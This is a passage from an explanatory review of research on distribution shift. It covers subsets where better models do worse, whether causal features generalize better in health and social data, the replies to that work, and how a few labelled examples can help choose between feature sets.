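| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays clearly have such a subset covering more than half of the test set. In Terra Incognita, a subset of 1,000 pictures had a correlation of −0.77. Salaudeen and colleagues' examples from it include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the pictures left out include centred bobcats in daylight. These examples differ in lighting and visibility as well as background.

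The 55,000 X-rays need not all be ones on which better models do worse, because adding pictures that every model gets right to a subset does not change the direction of its trend. The result means that removing the other 16,433 X-rays is enough to turn the overall trend negative. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not by how much.

### Can the selection itself create the pattern?

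OODSelect searches thousands of examples for ones on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Finding this reversal among the models used in the search would prove little, because it could be luck. Similarly, anyone who sees students' answers to a long exam can pick out questions that weak students happened to get right and strong students got wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose the algorithm's settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations. The correlations were still negative in the last group, so they were not just quirks of the models used for selection. In a stricter test, the researchers used different families of network design for selection and measurement. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion.

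They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets of a reasonable size had strong positive correlations, like the full test sets. The examples that most models got wrong usually had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than pick difficult examples. But among the chest X-rays, the 2,500 to 10,000 hardest examples had correlations of −0.30 to −0.44, compared with −0.95 to −0.99 for OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes, so difficulty could explain only part of the effect.

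A few unusual models could also distort an ordinary correlation, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the models' ranks. They report that their conclusions did not change. That is true for the chest X-rays but not for the large subset from hospital 5, where the ordinary correlation is −0.62 and the rank correlation is +0.28. With ranks, the largest subset from that hospital with a correlation of −0.3 or below falls from 41% of the test set to 10%, or 15,000 images.

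Because these checks use new models on the same selected examples, they show that the pattern extends to other models trained on the same data, but not that it would appear in new pictures from the same place. Testing that would require a description of the subset that could be applied to new data. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate such descriptions with vision and language models and got features such as frost and motion blur, but they found the results unreliable. For the chest X-rays, they could compare medical records. A category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full test set, a modest difference for a group that is supposed to explain the failure.

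The falling trend could also come from differences in labeling, because the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. A model that has learned the training hospitals' conventions more accurately may match the new hospital's labels less often. Held-out models would show the same trend because they learned from the same labels. If so, the rule for the label has changed, and a model that used only causal features would have the same problem.

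The negative correlations disappeared when the researchers tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets. Accuracy on the selected examples rose with accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. These models may have been trained on both sets of pictures, since many of the datasets are public, or on neither. In either case, the test would not compare familiar pictures with unfamiliar ones.

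## Do causal features transfer better in health and social data?

On photographs, a causal method that does no better than ordinary training may have failed to find the causal features. Tables of patients, students or households avoid this problem because their columns have names, such as "age" and "occupation". Researchers can use medical and social research to pick out the causes by hand, then test whether a model that uses only those columns does better in a new population.

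Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained each model on some groups of people and tested it on others. For example, they tested income models in New England after training them in other parts of the United States.

### Sorting the columns by hand

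Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each dataset as follows:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the target but may be affected by it in return, and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- **Anticausal** features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.
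- **Other** features have no clear causal link with the target.

The diabetes dataset has 25 features. Nastl and Hardt class four as causal: sex, education, marital status, and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They class body weight as only arguably causal, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can add weight. They put diet and exercise in the same group, since people often change their habits after a diagnosis. They class high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke as anticausal.

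For each set of features, the researchers trained tree ensembles (which combine many small decision trees), neural networks, and methods designed for distribution shift. They chose the settings using only data from the training domains.

### Using every feature worked best

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. The table gives four examples. The last column is the approximate range of the plotted results, which include a rule that always predicts the more common answer.

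| Task | New domain | Number of causal / arguably causal / all features | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 4 / 15 / 23 | 60–80% |
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 4 / 17 / 25 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 11 / 21 / 26 | 95–96% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 87–89% |

The choice of features mattered much more for income than for diabetes. Most people in the survey do not have diabetes, so predicting "no diabetes" for everyone is right most of the time. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models restricted to causal features gave nearly everyone the more common answer. Nastl and Hardt's conclusions did not change when they gave both answers equal weight.

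Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either, except in the hospital deaths task, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger with the causal features than with all features.

Five of the tasks had anticausal features. On their own, these features did about as well as a constant rule in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Adding them to the causal features raised accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. In the earlier linear example, an effect of the target also improved predictions as long as its equation changed only mildly.

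*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on some of the same tasks, with the same feature sets. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a tree ensemble) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
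| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost's accuracy fell by an average of 11.3 points from familiar to new domains with the causal features, 8.1 with the arguably causal ones and 8.2 with all of them. Using the strict causal set caused most of its loss in accuracy. With the arguably causal set, XGBoost was only 0.3 points less accurate than with all features, and three of the other methods were slightly more accurate. Reddy and colleagues averaged over a few random settings instead of tuning each method, so these small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that leaving out plausible causes does more harm than leaving out features that are not causes.

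### Testing the sorting

Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong group. To see whether this mattered, they removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no subset clearly beat the full set.

The exception was the task of predicting whether students in an online learning program would answer a question correctly. Removing the feature that records the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. The skill is a cause of whether a student answers correctly, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools. The new schools may have tested skills that were rare or absent in the training data.

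Eight tasks had enough training domains to test five algorithms that search for stable features, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation. None of the five beat standard models trained on the hand-picked, arguably causal features.

Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned features for only one, unemployment. The features were whether the person had worked in the previous week and how they were related to the head of the household, neither of which Nastl and Hardt class as a cause. In four tasks, the method rejected every set of features because none had the same relationship with the target in all the training domains. Some of the datasets had over 100,000 records, enough for the test to detect differences too small to matter. But the rejections could also mean that no set of the recorded features meets the theory's requirements.

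### What is missing from the causal sets

The guarantee that causal prediction has the lowest worst-case error assumes the data include all causes of the target. In the two intensive-care tasks, the causal sets contain 5 of 7,491 features. For hospital deaths, these are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. None of them shows why the patient is in intensive care. Vital signs are in the arguably causal set because they stand in for the patient's health but also affect treatment.

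A complete set of causes might perform much better than these five features. The diabetes data are also incomplete, since the 25 features leave out age, a well-known risk factor for the most common form of the disease. High blood pressure becomes more common with age, so it may improve predictions partly by serving as a proxy for age.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may leave out some causes. They do not dispute the theory but "challenge how realistic" its assumptions are. In their simulations, using all features gave the best predictions unless the shift affected only the anticausal features. Even then, the causal features did better only when the shift was strong.

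The equation relating the target to its causes can also vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

They name two medical problems where causal methods might help. In one, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. Patients with asthma were less likely to die, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A model that learned this correlation could wrongly recommend treating asthma patients at home.

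In the other, a hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, and models trained on raw data from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models remained fairly accurate when researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt think this may support causal modelling, if the groups reflect causal relationships.

### Were the causal features stable?

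Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining three of the tasks in which using causal features had done worst compared with using all features. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between domains.

Several features classed as causal changed the most. In the income task, these included race and place of birth. In a task about public health insurance, they included age and difficulties with vision or thinking. Many features not classed as causal changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified some features or lacked data on important confounders. They find it unsurprising that a model that could use the stable non-causal features did better.

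The plots are weaker evidence of misclassification than this suggests, because they show one feature at a time. The theory implies a stable relationship between the target and *all* its causes together. Suppose birthplace affects income differently in different occupations. The overall link between birthplace and income will then vary between regions with different mixes of occupations, even if the equation for income is the same everywhere.

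The insurance task also separates people with and without disabilities into different domains. In a domain without disabled people, everyone has the same value for difficulty with vision, so a model trained on that domain cannot learn how this feature affects insurance coverage, even if the true relationship is stable across domains.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which

target = a × x + s × (weighted sum of other features) + noise.

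The feature x is called causal and the others non-causal. In training, s is 1. If s stays the same in the test, the model that uses all the features does better, but if s changes to −1, the model that uses only x does better.

The simulation shows that dropping an unstable feature can improve predictions, but it does not isolate the effect of choosing causal features. The "non-causal" features appear in the equation that generates the target, so by the usual definition they are causes too. Changing s therefore changes the equation for the target, and the causal guarantee holds only if that equation stays the same.

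The two papers agree on much, including that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail in these datasets. Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods need to find real datasets where the methods work. Machlanski and colleagues object that the original study did not check whether features were stable before using them. Researchers could check this across the training domains, but they would be selecting stable features whether or not they are causal, and those features could still fail in the new domain.

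### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of models that use all features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

A hidden confounder can reverse the apparent direction of a relationship. In an invented example, suppose an unrecorded variable U is 1 throughout one region and 5 throughout another. The average of X equals U in each region, and Y is X − 2U plus noise. Within each region, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But between the regions, the average of X rises from 1 to 5 while the average of Y falls from −1 to −5, so a line fitted to the merged data can slope downwards. Reddy and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulated data, and invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and group DRO did not correct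 it.

A *proxy* for U is a recorded feature that carries information about U. It can help recover the true relationship even if it does not cause Y. When Reddy and colleagues added such proxies to simulated data, prediction errors fell.

This fits some of Nastl and Hardt's results. Removing the feature that identifies the hospital made predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, less accurate in the new domain. They suggest that hospitals serve groups of patients with different risks. But a proxy is useful only while it tracks the hidden factor, and a hospital's identity is of little use to a model if that hospital was not in the training data.

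Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation, but Reddy and colleagues' measurements on real data do not establish it. They estimate how much information the domain gives about the target once the features are known. For a yes-or-no target, this cannot exceed one bit, yet their estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets. Even accurate estimates could not distinguish a shift in a hidden confounder from a change in the equation for the target.

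They also argue that models should learn relationships specific to each environment, based on this equation:

information in the predictions = information in the features within each environment − information the model fails to use.

The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if knowing the environment does not change, on average, how informative the features are about the target. Hidden confounding does not guarantee this special case, so the simulations are better evidence for using proxies than the general equation is.

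### Using causal knowledge without discarding other features

A model can also use causal knowledge without restricting its inputs to causes. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. On US census data, the method kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when the state or the year changed. A rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the original features in two of the three shifts.

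This is evidence that building features from correlations can make predictions less robust. But it does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the comparison is between two ways of building features, not between a causal subset and all the features.

### Choosing between feature sets with a few labelled examples

In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, the models had no labels from the new domain, but a hospital adopting a model may have labels for a few of its own patients. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, June 2026) analyses when causal knowledge helps in that situation.

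They illustrate the problem with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. The target is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is the target plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, an amount t is added to both causes and to one symptom, while the equation for the other symptom stays the same. The table gives the average squared error, calculated from these equations, of models trained on the original population.

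| Shift t | One cause | Both causes | Both causes and the stable symptom | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The model with all the features is best for shifts below about 1.22. Above that, the model with both causes and the stable symptom is best. A model with only one of the causes is worse than the model with all the features at every shift size, because the shift in the missing cause also shifts the target. An incomplete set of causes can therefore be both less accurate and less robust, which may help explain why the strict causal sets did so badly.

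Someone who knows the causal graph but not the size of the shift has a short list of candidate models, and labelled examples from the new population can help choose between them. Kostin and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Train one model for each candidate set of features on the original data.
2. Split the labelled examples from the new population in half, and train a model on the first half alone.
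3. Discard any candidate whose predictions differ from that model's by more than its likely error. If none remain, use the model trained on the new examples.
4. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average. Discard those whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

The third step protects against ending up with a model much worse than one trained only on the new examples. Whether the procedure finds the best candidate depends on the *margin*, which is the difference in error between the best candidate and the others in the new population. The number of labelled examples needed is roughly proportional to

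log(number of candidates) / margin.

This result assumes linear models, bounded data, enough original data to train every candidate well, and a best candidate with low error compared with the best possible linear model. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on new examples can require a number of examples proportional to 1/margin². With a margin of 0.01, that means tens of thousands of examples instead of hundreds, ignoring constants.

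Kostin and colleagues also prove that, with two candidates and fewer than about 1/margin labelled examples, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate. When the margin is small, the two candidates have similar errors, so failing to match the better one adds little error.

Larger shifts make the choice easier. In the skin cancer example, the margin between using all the features and using the causes with the stable symptom is 0.056 when t is 1 and 0.83 when t is 3. By the formula, choosing between them at the smaller shift takes 15 times as many labelled examples. In simulations with only four labelled examples, the procedure did poorly on medium-sized shifts, but with eight it came much closer to the best stable model.

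Causal knowledge helps by reducing the number of candidate feature sets. When Kostin and colleagues studied the activity of ten genes, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so they had to consider all 512 subsets of the nine predictors. Considering every subset would be impossible with the 7,491 features of the intensive-care data. The minimum number of labelled examples the procedure needs also grows with the number of features, so data of that size may require thousands of examples rather than a few.

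A hospital could instead start with the three feature sets that Nastl and Hardt chose by hand. The theory covers numerical predictions from linear models, so its formula does not apply directly to their yes-or-no tasks. On average, XGBoost scored 7 percentage points higher with all features than with the strict causal set, but only 0.3 points higher than with the arguably causal set. Data from a modest number of local patients might therefore be enough to rule out the strict set, but probably not to show which of the other two is better.
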